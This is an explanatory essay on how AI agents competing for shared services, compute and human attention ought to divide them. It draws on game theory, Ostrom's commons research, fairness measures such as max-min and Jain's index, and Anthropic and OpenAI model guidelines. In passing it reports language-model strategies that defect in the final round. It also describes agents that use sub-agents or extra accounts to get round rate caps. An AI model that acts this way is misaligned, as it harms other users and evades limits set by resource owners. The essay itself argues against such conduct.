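# How an AI agent should behave when competing with other agents for shared scarce resources

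## Shared scarce resources and why agents overuse them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, usually a language model with tools such as a browser or a code runner. The person or organisation whose instructions it acts on is its principal. Agents with different principals often draw on the same limited resources, such as a web service that answers only so many requests a minute, a pool of processors, or the working time of a person who reads their messages. A shared resource, which economists call a common-pool resource, is one that is open to many users and where each use leaves less for others. The other users are the people and agents who also draw on it. They don't give this agent instructions, but what it takes affects them.

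*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) motivates its study of simulated agent populations with an example. Many assistants, each working for a different user, call one online service. The service has a rate limit, a cap on how many requests it accepts in a given time. Each assistant can send requests as fast as its user's task could use them, or hold some back. When too many go at full speed, the service slows down for all of them. The assistants can easily operate the service, but deciding how much to use it is hard when they don't know who the others are and have no channel for agreeing on a norm.

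Situations like this are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by taking more, but all end up worse off if everyone does. Restraint means taking less than one could, so that the resource stays usable for others or for later. An agent is greedy if it takes as much as it can regardless of the effect on others, whether or not it intends harm.

Public software registries, the libraries from which programmers' tools fetch ready-made components, already carry this kind of load. One developer running dozens of agents can put as much strain on the Open VSX Registry, a free store of code-editor extensions, as twenty or more traditional users, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Scaling the Open VSX Registry responsibly with rate limiting*. The foundation is moving from one limit for everybody to tiers that fit different patterns of use. Maven Central, a registry for the Java language that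 the company Sonatype runs, has a very lopsided version of the problem. By the count in Sonatype's *Maven Central and the Tragedy of the Commons*, 1% of IP addresses use 83% of its bandwidth. (That probably overstates how few the heavy users are, since a whole company or cloud platform can sit behind one address.)

Few of these heavy users mean any harm. Sonatype's *Open Is Not Costless Reclaiming Sustainable Infrastructure* attributes much of the pressure to respectable organisations whose build systems download the same files over and over. Willis and colleagues also point to crawlers competing to collect training data that accidentally knocked small code-hosting sites offline.

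### Rate limits, compute and attention

Shared resources differ in ways that affect how an agent should treat them. The table compares three of them on four points. Its entries describe the usual case, and exceptions are easy to find.

| | Rate-limited service | Pool of compute | A person's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it refill? | Yes, as each time window passes | Yes, when a job ends; an idle hour is gone for good | Slowly, with rest |
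| Does use leave lasting damage? | Little, unless overload breaks the service or the operator cuts the limit | Little from ordinary jobs | Yes: someone who gets too many needless messages may stop reading any |
| Does anyone enforce a limit? | The operator, automatically | Usually the owner, through quotas or a scheduler | Rarely |
| Can users see each other? | Usually not | Sometimes, through a job queue | Usually not; each agent knows only its own messages |

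Heavy use of a shared service now can mean a smaller allowance later. Maven Central's rate limits "will move downward" over time, according to Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits*. A 429, the standard code for a request refused under a rate limit, doesn't always mean that the agent itself made too many requests. Sonatype's *I think I am being grouped with other traffic* explains that unrelated organisations often reach the registry through the same outgoing addresses. The registry then counts them as one big consumer, so a modest user can get a 429 because of traffic it can't see.

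A resource that regrows can still be used up. In one of the games that Willis and colleagues use, players log a forest. Say the full stock is 100. If every player cuts with restraint, they take 50 in total, and the remaining 50 grows back to 100 by the next round. Fifty is the sustainable limit, the most that all users together can take in a period without leaving less for the next. If half the players take twice their restrained share, 25 remains and grows back only to 62.5. If all of them do, nothing remains and the forest never grows back.

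In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a resource with a milder form of this property, an electricity reserve that refills each round but loses capacity when its users run it too low. They suggest that compute pools and rate-limited infrastructure pose the same problem. The comparison is loose for a plain cluster of processors, because heavy use today barely reduces tomorrow's supply. It fits human attention rather better. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) listed advertising signs in the line of sight, along with sewage and noxious fumes, among the things people dump into a commons. Attention depends more than the other two resources on the agent's own restraint, because an agent gets no 429 error when it wastes a reader's time.

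### The public goods game

Economists study the incentive to overuse shared resources with a simple game. Each of *n* players has one unit and either cooperates by putting it into a common pot or defects by keeping it. The pot doubles and everyone gets an equal share, including defectors. If *c* players cooperate, each player ends up with 2*c*/*n*, plus 1 if they defected. On the shared service, cooperating means holding back requests, which slows the assistant that does it but makes the service a little faster for everyone.

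With four players the payoffs are these:

| Cooperators | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | – | 1 |

All four players prefer the top row, where each earns 2, to the bottom row, where each earns 1. But whatever the others do, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting keeps 1 unit and loses only 2/4 of a unit from their share of the pot, a net gain of 0.5. Each player therefore does better by defecting, and when all four defect for this reason, they earn 1 each.

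With 64 players instead of four, full cooperation still earns each player 2 and full defection still earns each player 1, so each has just as much at stake. But a player who switches to defection still gains 1 and now loses only 2/64, about 0.03, so the net gain rises from 0.5 to 0.97. Each victim also barely notices the harm, because a lone defector among 64 cuts the others' payoffs from 2 to 1.97, while a lone defector among four cuts them from 2 to 1.5. Cooperators earn more than the all-defect payoff of 1 only when more than half the group cooperates, which now takes 33 players instead of three.

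### Repeated play and the last round

Most agents use a service more than once, so a player who defects today can lose the others' cooperation tomorrow. Suppose that the game continues with probability *p* after every round, and that everyone cooperates until somebody defects, after which nobody cooperates again. Cooperating throughout then earns 2/(1 − *p*) on average. In the group of four, defecting at once earns 2.5 now and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 2.5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when *p* is at least 1/3. For 64 players the threshold is about 0.49, and it never passes 1/2 however large the group grows.

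In theory, then, large groups can avoid overusing a resource, but the threat that sustains their cooperation is hard to carry out. Sixty-three players would have to notice a loss of 0.03 and respond by ruining the resource for everyone, including themselves. With two players, retaliation is easy because only one other player could be responsible, so the punishment reaches the right one. Willis and colleagues note that such strategies are harder to apply in games with many players.

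People respond to the prospect of future dealings roughly as the theory predicts. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had volunteers play the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma, for money. They cooperated 9% of the time when they met once. When each round had a 3/4 chance of leading to another, they cooperated more often, but still only 38% of the time. Dal Bó also ran two versions with a continuation chance of 1/2 and slightly different payoffs, chosen so that mutual cooperation was a stable outcome for rational players in only one of them. Both players cooperated in almost 19% of cases in that version and in under 3% in the other.

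Repetition is less able to sustain cooperation when everyone knows which round is last. Players defect in the final round because they have no future cooperation to lose. Since everyone can foresee this, cooperating in the round before brings no later benefit, so players defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Economists call this backward induction. Real people don't follow it all the way. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one. Players learned to cooperate up to some round and then defect, and the first defection came earlier as they gained experience, though this change could be very slow. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *CoopEval* that it is crucial for rational players not to know when the repetition ends.

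An agent may well know when its use of a service will end. Once its task finishes, its deadline arrives, or its session closes, it has no further stake in the service, even though others still use it. When Willis and colleagues had language models write strategies under a selfish instruction, those strategies almost always defected in the final round.

### Ruin, or rules

Hardin made the pessimistic case famous with the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal gets nearly the whole gain, which Hardin writes as +1. The resulting overgrazing counts as −1, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so he bears only a fraction of it. Every herdsman reasons the same way, so they all keep adding animals. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." The 64-player game has the same arithmetic, with a gain of 1 set against a loss of 2/64.

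Hardin did not expect appeals to conscience to help, so he proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected. One of his examples is the parking meter, which lets people park for as long as they like but charges them more the longer they stay. Rate limits are a similar remedy, though operators usually impose them without asking anyone to agree.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades checking whether commons really do end in ruin, and found that often they don't. In Nepal, the irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves generally grew more rice, shared water more evenly and stayed in better repair than the government's. Ostrom could not find particular rules that worked everywhere, but the arrangements that lasted had broad features in common:

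- It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who pay more of the costs get more of the benefits.
- Most of the people under the rules have a say in changing them.
- Monitors who answer to the users, or are users, watch both the takings and the state of the resource.
- Penalties start very small and grow for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
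- The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
- Where the resource is part of something larger, governance works in layers.

Michael Cox and two colleagues later examined more than a hundred studies that had tested this list. Two-thirds of the studies confirmed that robust systems have most of these features and failed ones don't.

Ostrom's laboratory work shows when Hardin's logic holds. With Roy Gardner and James Walker, Ostrom gave eight people tokens to invest either at a fixed return or in a shared resource whose return fell as the total invested rose. Standard theory predicted that the group would put 64 tokens in the shared resource, though it would have earned far more by putting in 36. Players who couldn't talk put in more than 64. Once they could meet face to face between rounds, joint earnings rose sharply, although their promises weren't binding, and groups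 that also chose their own system of fines reached 90% of the best possible result. Hardin and Ostrom therefore disagree less than it seems. Strangers who cannot communicate, and so cannot develop norms or penalties, do overuse what they share, and the assistants on the rate-limited service are in that position.

### When the users are AI agents

Anonymity is the most obvious obstacle. A farmer knows whose field lies upstream, but an agent typically sees a slow response or a refusal, with no sign of who else is asking or how badly they need the service. In the energy reserve that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built, the agents can't communicate or see what the others took before. Most of Ostrom's conditions assume that users can recognise one another, so somebody would have to build in a way for agents to do this, along with any penalties or binding contracts.

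Agents' speed makes the problem worse. Graduated penalties work because there is time for a quiet warning before the damage is done, but an agent can send thousands of requests before any person notices a problem. The number of users can also grow quickly, because adding one no longer requires another person. When one developer starts fifty agents, a group that resembled the four-player game begins to resemble the 64-player one.

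Many of those agents may also be copies of one model. Farmers who share a canal differ in temperament, and a few greedy ones can go unnoticed among moderate neighbours. Copies given the same instructions and information tend to make the same choices, so if one retries immediately after a refusal, a thousand may do so in the same second. This uniformity can also protect the resource, since a developer who gets the default behaviour right does so for every copy. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues test their agents in self-play, meaning that all the agents in a run are copies of one model, so any damage they do affects the same population in later rounds.

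Finally, people oversee agents differently from how they oversee themselves. Agents make decisions about a shared service too quickly and too often for a user to approve each one, so Willis and colleagues argue that it is natural for humans to oversee the policy, the general instruction from which the agent works out its individual choices. A user who writes "finish this as quickly as possible" has in effect settled many small questions about other people's access, probably without considering them. But people can read a policy in advance, which they can't do with a farmer's character. Willis and colleagues had each model describe its strategy in ordinary language and then turn the description into code, so that a developer could inspect, test and reject it before any agent used the shared resource.

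## What an agent owes its principal and the other users

A developer who writes an agent's policy in advance has to decide whose interests the agent should consider. The agent owes its principal effort. Its obligations to the other users are less obvious, since most of them will never know it was there. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues ask Claude to give weight to the interests of people who aren't its principals. So the other users' interests should count, and the developer has to decide how much.

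### One overnight job, four answers

Suppose a principal gives an agent a job at 10 p.m. that takes 10,000 requests to a shared service and is due at 8 a.m. The service can answer 120 requests a minute in total, and its operator caps each account at 100. Four other users need 20 a minute each until midnight and 5 each after that. When more requests arrive than the service can answer, the surplus fails at random, so everyone loses the same proportion. The agent resends its failed requests within its cap, but the other users are people, and they give up when their requests fail.

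The simplest policy is for the agent to take all that the rules allow. The principal pays for the agent and can't supervise it all night, so they want it to be wholly on their side, much as a lawyer would be. The limits are public, and the other users may go just as fast. An agent that slows down for strangers delays its principal's work because of its own moral opinions. This policy also requires no knowledge of the other users, which is an advantage when the agent can't see them. Here the agent sends 100 requests a minute, so the service receives 180 and drops a third. The agent has 8,000 answers by midnight and finishes at 00:20. The other four users lose 3,200 of the 9,600 requests they needed that evening.

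This policy relies heavily on the cap, but staying within the cap is weak evidence that a given rate does no harm. The five accounts may each send 100 requests a minute, for a total of 500, and the service can answer only 120. The operator set the cap that high because the five accounts rarely all use the service heavily at once.

An agent could instead take a fair share even where no rule requires it. Rules always leave gaps, and a principal who gains from a gap tonight will be one of the users who can lose from it tomorrow. The agent also doesn't have to decide whose work matters more. An equal split of the 120 requests a minute gives each of the five users 24. The other four want only 20 each, which leaves 40 for the agent. At that rate it has 4,800 answers by midnight, when the others go to bed. It then speeds up to 100 a minute and finishes at 00:52, without anyone losing a request.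 However, the agent has to estimate how many other users there are and what they need, and a bad estimate makes it either take too much or work more slowly than it needs to.

The best argument for maximising the total benefit to everyone is that equal shares can be wasteful. Treating a request that checks a patient's allergies the same as one that refreshes a sports score looks like a mistake. With the job due at eight, this policy gives the same result as the fair share, because going faster would make other people's requests fail and only finish the job half an hour earlier, while the principal is asleep.

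When interests really conflict, an agent that weighs everyone's needs will tend to favour its principal, because it knows its principal's needs in detail and the others' hardly at all. Even if it could correct for this, it would then drop the principal's job whenever a stranger's was worth slightly more, and few people would hire it. Nobody has authorised it to make such trades either. OpenAI (2025) rules them out fairly directly in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. A model may consider the company's aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting its principles, but it should never act directly to benefit humanity unless someone instructs it to.

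The last policy leaves all limits to the resource's operator, because the operator sees the whole load, answers to all the users and can change the limits for everyone at once, while each agent sees only its own traffic. An agent following this policy can look like one that takes all the rules allow, but it defers to the operator and doesn't look for gaps in the rules. If the operator posts a request that bulk jobs wait until midnight, the agent waits, even though nothing enforces the request, and finishes at 01:40 with no harm to anyone. An agent set on taking its full allowance would ignore the notice. If the operator has posted nothing, however, the two agents behave identically and 3,200 requests fail. The policy works only as well as the operator does, and when the shared resource is a person's attention, there is usually no operator to set limits.

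Running at full speed would save the principal 32 minutes overnight but disrupt 3,200 of other people's requests. With seven hours to spare, it isn't hard to choose the fair share. The choice would be hard if the deadline moved to 00:30.

| Policy | Job due at 08:00 | Job due at 00:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Take all that the rules allow | Done at 00:20; others lose 3,200 | All 10,000 in time; others lose 3,200 |
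| Take a fair share | Done at 00:52; others lose none | 7,800 in time; others lose none |
| Maximise total benefit | Done at 00:52; others lose none | Either 7,800 in time and no losses, or all 10,000 and others lose 2,200 |
| Leave it to the operator, who is silent | Done at 00:20; others lose 3,200 | All 10,000 in time; others lose 3,200 |
| Leave it to the operator, who asks bulk jobs to wait until midnight | Done at 01:40; others lose none | 3,000 in time; others lose none |

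If an agent maximising total benefit judged the deadline important enough, it would send about 76 requests a minute until midnight, just fast enough to finish at 00:30. It would get 2,200 more answers in time than it would with the fair share, and the other users would get 2,200 fewer before midnight, because the service has no spare capacity until then. Whether that is worth it depends on what the requests are for, and the agent knows that for only one of the five users.

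### When competition excuses pushing hard

People who act for one side often claim that their role permits things that would otherwise be wrong. A defence lawyer casts doubt on a truthful witness, and a negotiator conceals the price that the client would accept. *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), by the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, examines such claims, starting with the extreme case of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Sanson served Louis XVI and later guillotined him for the revolutionaries with the same professional detachment. Applbaum argues that a role doesn't by itself change what an act does to the person on the receiving end, so a deception called "zealous advocacy" still deceives somebody. Any permission that a role carries has to be justified by the wider arrangement the role belongs to, and it has to be justifiable to the people who lose by it.

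Courtroom advocacy has such a justification because the other side also has a lawyer, a judge enforces the procedure, and the clash should bring out facts that neither lawyer would volunteer. None of this applies to the rate-limited service, where the four other users don't know that they are in a contest and no judge is watching. The agent can explain their failed requests by saying it was finishing its principal's job, but that gives them no reason to accept the loss.

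Joseph Heath, who works on business ethics, asks the same question about markets in his essay collection *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). Firms that undercut one another are in something like a social dilemma, since all of them would earn more if they agreed to keep prices high. Society deliberately leaves them in it because customers gain from the lower prices. For Heath, that benefit excuses the hard pursuit of profit and also sets its limits. A firm may win by selling something cheaper or better, but not by dumping its waste on the neighbours or misleading its customers, because those tactics exploit situations where competition stops producing that benefit.

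Heath's test transfers well to shared resources. When two bakers undercut each other, the town gets cheaper bread, but when two trawlers race for the same cod, the town ends up with less cod. Agents racing on the rate-limited service are like the trawlers. The service answers 120 requests a minute no matter how many they send, so at best one user gains what another loses, and the failed requests and retries are wasted. The outcome is worse in the forest game that Willis and colleagues used, where a group that cuts too much leaves no forest for anyone. No bystander benefits in either case, so the usual excuse for competing does not apply.

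Much competition for scarce resources passes the test, and an agent that refused all of it would be useless. If a principal wants the last ticket to a concert, the agent should buy it. Someone would get that seat anyway, buyers know they are competing with each other, and the concert goes ahead regardless. Holding forty seats in a basket while the principal decides is different, because it stops other people from buying seats that nobody has bought.

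A price can also restore the excuse. If the operator charges more per request as load rises, an agent that wants more capacity has to pay for the crowding it causes, and capacity tends to go to people who value it more (or who have more money, a common objection to prices). A principal's business rivalry doesn't extend the excuse. Two software companies may compete as hard as they like on their products, but that gives neither a reason to clog the public registry they both download from.

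### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution puts Claude on its principal's side, with limits. It says that in a negotiation Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Claude should be courteous to other people's AI agents, which may include copies of Claude, as long as they are courteous back. It doesn't have to follow their instructions, and it can treat them with suspicion if they show ill intent. For cases where a client's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of outsiders, the constitution compares Claude to a building contractor who builds what the client wants but won't break the safety codes that protect other people.

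Some of the constitution's general guidance is also relevant to request rates, although it was written with other cases in mind. The constitution holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgement than for what a principal explicitly requests, and it treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that someone else commits with its help. An agent usually chooses its request rate itself and directly causes any harm that results. The principal said "by morning", and the agent chose 100 requests a minute. The constitution also asks Claude to consider how likely, severe, reversible and widespread a harm would be. By those measures, an evening of slow service for four people is a small harm, and an outage at a hospital's booking system is a large one.

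They also suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending it the same message, because its decisions work more like policies than like single choices. In the overnight job, for example, if all five users ran agents at full speed, the service would receive 500 requests a minute and drop 76% of them. Each user would get 24 answers a minute, exactly the equal share, so running at full speed gains a user something only while others don't do it.

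Slowness still has no value in itself. Askell and colleagues argue that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, and an agent that leaves capacity idle at three in the morning out of politeness fails its principal without helping anyone else.

OpenAI starts from what the user has authorised. According to the *Model Release Notes* (2026), it added two relevant principles to the Model Spec in September 2025, as its models began to act as agents. One of them requires the user and agent to share an understanding of the agent's scope of autonomy, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must stop and check. The October 2025 text forbids acquiring resources or starting sub-agents unless the instructions explicitly authorise it, so an agent would need permission before starting fifty sub-agents to beat the deadline. Any sub-agents must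 work under the same scope. A separate rule bars models from accumulating compute, data or credentials as a goal of their own.

The other principle concerns side effects. OpenAI asks agents to act in proportion to the task and to choose approaches that are "minimally disruptive" to both the user and non-users. Its examples, such as spending money, sending emails and deleting files, mostly concern the user's own affairs, but the wording also covers the four people whose requests fail.

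OpenAI has since revised the Spec. The version of 29 October 2026, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around five values, including care and minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. These values suggest that an agent on a crowded service should show restraint.

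Another change may have the opposite effect. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the differences between versions, that OpenAI moved the principle on side effects from root level, which nobody can override, to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays the view of Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. The change matters in principle for shared resources, because a user can reasonably waive side effects that fall on the user, such as a higher bill or a messier folder, but can't waive a cost on behalf of four strangers. An override probably wouldn't entitle an agent to ignore an overload, since the value of minimising harm still applies, but the 2025 arrangement was clearer. The new version also includes a note that models should not get round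 a restriction through delegation or indirect action, which covers spreading one job over several sub-agents to escape a cap.

Neither company says in these passages how much of a busy service an agent should leave for a rival agent. Anthropic's guidance on other agents deals with courtesy, trust and whose instructions to follow. OpenAI's phrase about non-users covers rival agents' principals but gives no measure of disruption. Askell and colleagues expect to give more detailed guidance on settings where Claude works with other AI systems and automated pipelines. Until that guidance exists, whoever deploys the agent has to supply the rule.

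### Who pays for restraint

The most serious objection to a fair-share default is that the principal loses time to it without having chosen it. They have a subscription and a deadline, but their agent is running at 40 a minute when it could run at 100, for the sake of people they have never met. If a human assistant did this secretly, the employer would have a fair complaint. The principal can also lose more than 32 minutes if a competitor's agent isn't holding back.

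This objection is strong mainly because the restraint is secret. Askell and colleagues count it as a failure when Claude helps with a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why, and they want Claude to be open about any way it is holding back. So the agent should restrain itself by default and tell the principal that it is doing so. At ten o'clock it can send one message saying that the service is busy, that it is running at 40 requests a minute until the load drops, that it expects to finish before one, and that the principal can ask for more speed. A developer can also decide this beforehand. OpenAI's 2025 text proposes recording an agent's scope in a form with fields such as the latest finishing time and the maximum cost, and the form could easily include a request rate.

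The principal may change the default, but only within the resource owner's rules. The capacity belongs to the owner, so the principal can't authorize an agent to break those rules. If the cap is 100, the principal has no right to tell the agent to send 300 by using three accounts.

Letting the principal override the fair-share default leaves other users exposed. The owner's rules in the example allow 100 requests a minute, so the principal can tell the agent to run at full speed, and the other four then lose their 3,200 requests. A designer who finds that unacceptable should press the operator for better limits, because an agent that overrules both its principal and the resource owner has appointed itself regulator. The default is still useful. A principal whose job is due at eight has no reason to override it, and most overnight jobs probably have that kind of slack. When a principal does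 override it, the decision is made by a person who knows how it will affect others, rather than by a program by accident. The principal can choose to inconvenience others within the rules, but no instruction makes it acceptable to crash the service.

### An order of decision

The fair share makes the best default of the four policies, provided that it operates inside the owner's rules and gives way when there is good reason. An agent can work through the considerations in this order:

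1. **Rules.** Find out what the resource's owner allows and keep to it, including posted requests that nothing enforces. Don't use extra accounts or sub-agents to get round a limit.
2. **Harm to others.** Even within the rules, stay below any rate that is likely to break the service or cut someone off from something they urgently need. The principal can't waive this.
3. **Fair share.** While others are waiting, take no more than a fair share. When nobody is, use the idle capacity.
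4. **The principal's urgency.** If the fair share would miss a deadline that matters, look first for savings that cost nobody anything, such as dropping duplicate requests, doing the most important ones first or asking the operator for a temporary increase. Go beyond the fair share only if the rules permit it and the principal, knowing the cost to others, chooses it.
5. **When to ask.** Ask when the job will otherwise fail or come in late, when it needs more money or access than the principal agreed to, or when the harm to others is uncertain and hard to undo. In other cases carry on and report the pace, because people who get constant requests for confirmation start approving them unread.

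If the deadline is 00:30, the agent can work out at 22:00 that with a fair share it will finish 7,800 requests on time and the rest 22 minutes late. It should tell the principal then, while they are still awake and can say which 7,800 they need first.

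## Working out a fair share of requests and compute

An agent that means to take no more than its fair share has to work out how much that is. A fair share is the amount a stated allocation rule gives one user, based on the supply and what everyone else wants. Several rules sound fair but can give the same user very different amounts.

### Four ways to divide 600 requests

Suppose a service accepts 600 requests a minute and four users want to send 50, 100, 300 and 400. That makes 850, so at least 250 requests a minute will go unserved.

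The simplest rule is an equal split of 150 each. Nobody has to state or prove a need, and an agent can work out its share from the limit and the number of users. But the first two users can't use all of their 150, so 150 requests a minute go to waste while the other two are 400 short.

Dividing in proportion to need wastes nothing. Every user gets 600/850 of what they asked for, about 71%, and everyone's work slows by the same factor. But users who claim more get more. If the fourth user asks for 800 instead of 400, its allocation rises from 282 to 384, and the first user's drops from 35 to 24. Even when all the claims are honest, a user who wanted only 50 gets less than that because another wanted 400.

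Max-min fairness avoids both problems. It raises everyone's allocation at the same pace and stops for each user once they have what they asked for:

1. Divide 600 by four, which gives 150.
2. Two users want less than 150, so they get their full 50 and 100.
3. Divide the remaining 450 between the other two. Each gets 225, and since both want more than that, the supply is used up.

The result is 50, 100, 225 and 225. Nobody can get more unless someone with the same amount or less gives something up. The agent's 40 requests a minute in the overnight job were a max-min share too.

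Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues list two attractive properties of max-min in *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a talk on sharing data centres. Each of *n* users can have at least 1/*n* of the resource if they want it, and nobody gains by asking for more than they need. The fourth user, for example, gets 225 whether they ask for 800 or 8,000. The talk describes max-min as the only reasonable rule with both properties.

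This method is hardest on big users. The fourth user gets 56% of what it wanted while the first two get everything, which looks wrong if the big job belongs to a hospital and the small ones are hobbies. Weights can correct this. If the fourth user has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1, the third user gets 150 of the last 450 and the fourth gets 300. Weights are safer than a strict order of priority. Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* that under strict priority, one customer with a permanent backlog of urgent work can starve everyone with lower priority.

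| Rule | Wants 50 | Wants 100 | Wants 300 | Wants 400 | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Proportional to need | 35 | 71 | 212 | 282 | 0 |
| Max-min | 50 | 100 | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| Max-min, fourth user weighted double | 50 | 100 | 150 | 300 | 0 |

Max-min fairness is the best default for an agent. The resource's owner should set any weights, and may sell them as service tiers. An agent that gives itself a weight of 2 because its own job seems important takes more than its fair share.

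### Several resources at once

Computing jobs need both processors and memory, and users need them in different proportions. In 2011, Ghodsi and colleagues extended max-min to this case with dominant resource fairness. A user's dominant resource is the one they hold the largest fraction of, and that fraction is their dominant share. The rule applies max-min to these dominant shares.

In their example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so B's dominant resource is processors, at 3/9 a task. The scheduler always gives the next task to whoever has the smaller dominant share. If A goes first, it proceeds like this:

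| Next task | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | Processors in use | Memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/9 | 0 | 1 | 4 GB |
| B | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4 | 5 GB |
| A | 4/9 | 3/9 | 5 | 9 GB |
| B | 4/9 | 6/9 | 8 | 10 GB |
| A | 6/9 | 6/9 | 9 | 14 GB |

A runs three tasks and B runs two, and each holds two-thirds of the resource it needs most. The last 4 GB stay idle because no processor is left to use them.

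Other rules would use that memory. An economist might give each user half of everything and let them trade. By Ghodsi and colleagues' figures, A then ends up with 91% of the memory and B with 55% of the processors. Together they run about 5.7 tasks instead of 5, but B does worse than under dominant resource fairness. B can also raise its share of the processors to 60% by falsely claiming that its tasks need 2 GB instead of 1. The same lie gains it nothing under dominant resource fairness. Joe-Wong, Sen and colleagues, in *Multi-Resource Allocation*, treat the choice as a trade-off between fairness and efficiency, and offer families of fairness measures that balance the two differently.

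Agents meet the same problem when they call a language model, because providers often cap both requests and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per minute. Kosorin and colleagues built a mock service with both caps and gave it three customers entitled to equal shares, one sending prompts of 800 tokens and two sending prompts of 80. When the customers' software just retried after refusals, the first customer got 1.76 times its fair share and the other two each got about half of theirs. The researchers then added a gate called Backpressure, which checks the requests and tokens each call will use against a shared record before the call is sent. The heavy customer fell to 0.99 of its fair share and the light ones rose to about 0.80. An agent that counts only its requests can therefore take far more than its fair share without noticing.

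### Measuring how even a division is

The usual measure of evenness is Jain's fairness index, from Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*. If *n* users receive amounts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the index is

*J* = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)² / (*n* × (*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²))

Jain's fairness index equals 1 when all users receive the same amount and 1/*n* when one of *n* users receives everything. In Jain et al.'s example, someone divides $20 among 100 people by giving 10 of them $2 each and the rest nothing. The index is 0.1, which is the fraction of people who received any money.

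The score depends heavily on what *x* stands for. If *x* is the number of requests each user gets, the max-min division above scores 0.79 and the proportional one 0.69. If *x* is the fraction of their demand that each user gets, max-min scores 0.95 and proportional scores the maximum of 1. The inventors left this choice to whoever uses the index. For users with unequal rights, they suggested dividing what each user gets by what it is entitled to.

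Kosorin and colleagues did this in another test, with six customers in three priority classes. The lowest class ran four times as many workflows as the highest, and with ordinary retries it got about four times the service, the reverse of what the operator intended. Backpressure restored the intended order and raised the index from 0.60 to 0.89, but reduced throughput by about 10%. With the priority weights switched off, the index was still 0.84, so it barely reflected whether the urgent work came first. It also doesn't measure waste. If the four users got 10 requests each and the other 560 went unused, the index would be 1. Anyone who reports it should also report the total work served.

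### Who counts as one user

So far each user has been one party with one demand. Suppose one principal runs nine agents on the 600-request service and another runs one, and every agent would use as many requests as it could get. Splitting the requests equally among agents gives the first principal 540 requests a minute and the second 60, while splitting them equally between principals gives each 300.

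If every agent gets an equal share, a principal can raise its own share by starting more agents. With 99 agents, the first principal would get 594 of the 600 requests and leave the second with 6. Starting another agent is easy, so every principal has a reason to do the same, and a rule meant to prevent a race leads to a new race to add agents.

Internet engineers argued over a similar problem years ago. The network's usual rules gave roughly equal speed to each flow, meaning each transfer between two programs, so file-sharing software took a larger share by opening many flows and keeping them going for longer. Briscoe's *Flow Rate Fairness* compares this to calling food rations fair because the boxes are the same size, however many boxes each person gets. It argues that fairness only makes sense between people, companies and institutions, and that it must account for history. If a refugee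 camp divides each loaf equally among whoever is queuing, a person who joins every queue may be greedy or starving, and nobody can tell which from one queue.

Briscoe's own proposal was to hold users accountable for the congestion they cause, measured by the total amount of their traffic that the network drops or marks as a sign of congestion over time. In the overnight job, the agent running at full speed sends 100 requests a minute and loses a third of them, which comes to 4,000 failures by midnight. Each of the other four users has 800. If the agent divided the job among nine sub-agents, their failures would still add up to 4,000. The agent can also count its own failures without knowing how many other users there are.

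Floyd and Allman (2008), in *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic*, responded by defending rough equality between flows, because it requires little of the network and had given most people a usable share for twenty years. They also doubted that people had agreed to "you get what you pay for" as the principle for sharing the internet. They left open what should count as one flow, but mentioned a web standard under which a single user's browser should keep no more than two lasting connections to any server. A developer could similarly cap the number of agents that one job may use on a service.

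In most cases, shares should be allocated per principal rather than per agent, because the principal decides how many agents to run. An agent that starts sub-agents should divide its own share among them. If that share is 300 requests a minute, a main agent and eight sub-agents could have about 33 each, or whatever split suits the job. They need to draw on a shared budget, because a sub-agent that knows only its own rate can't tell when the group has exceeded its limit.

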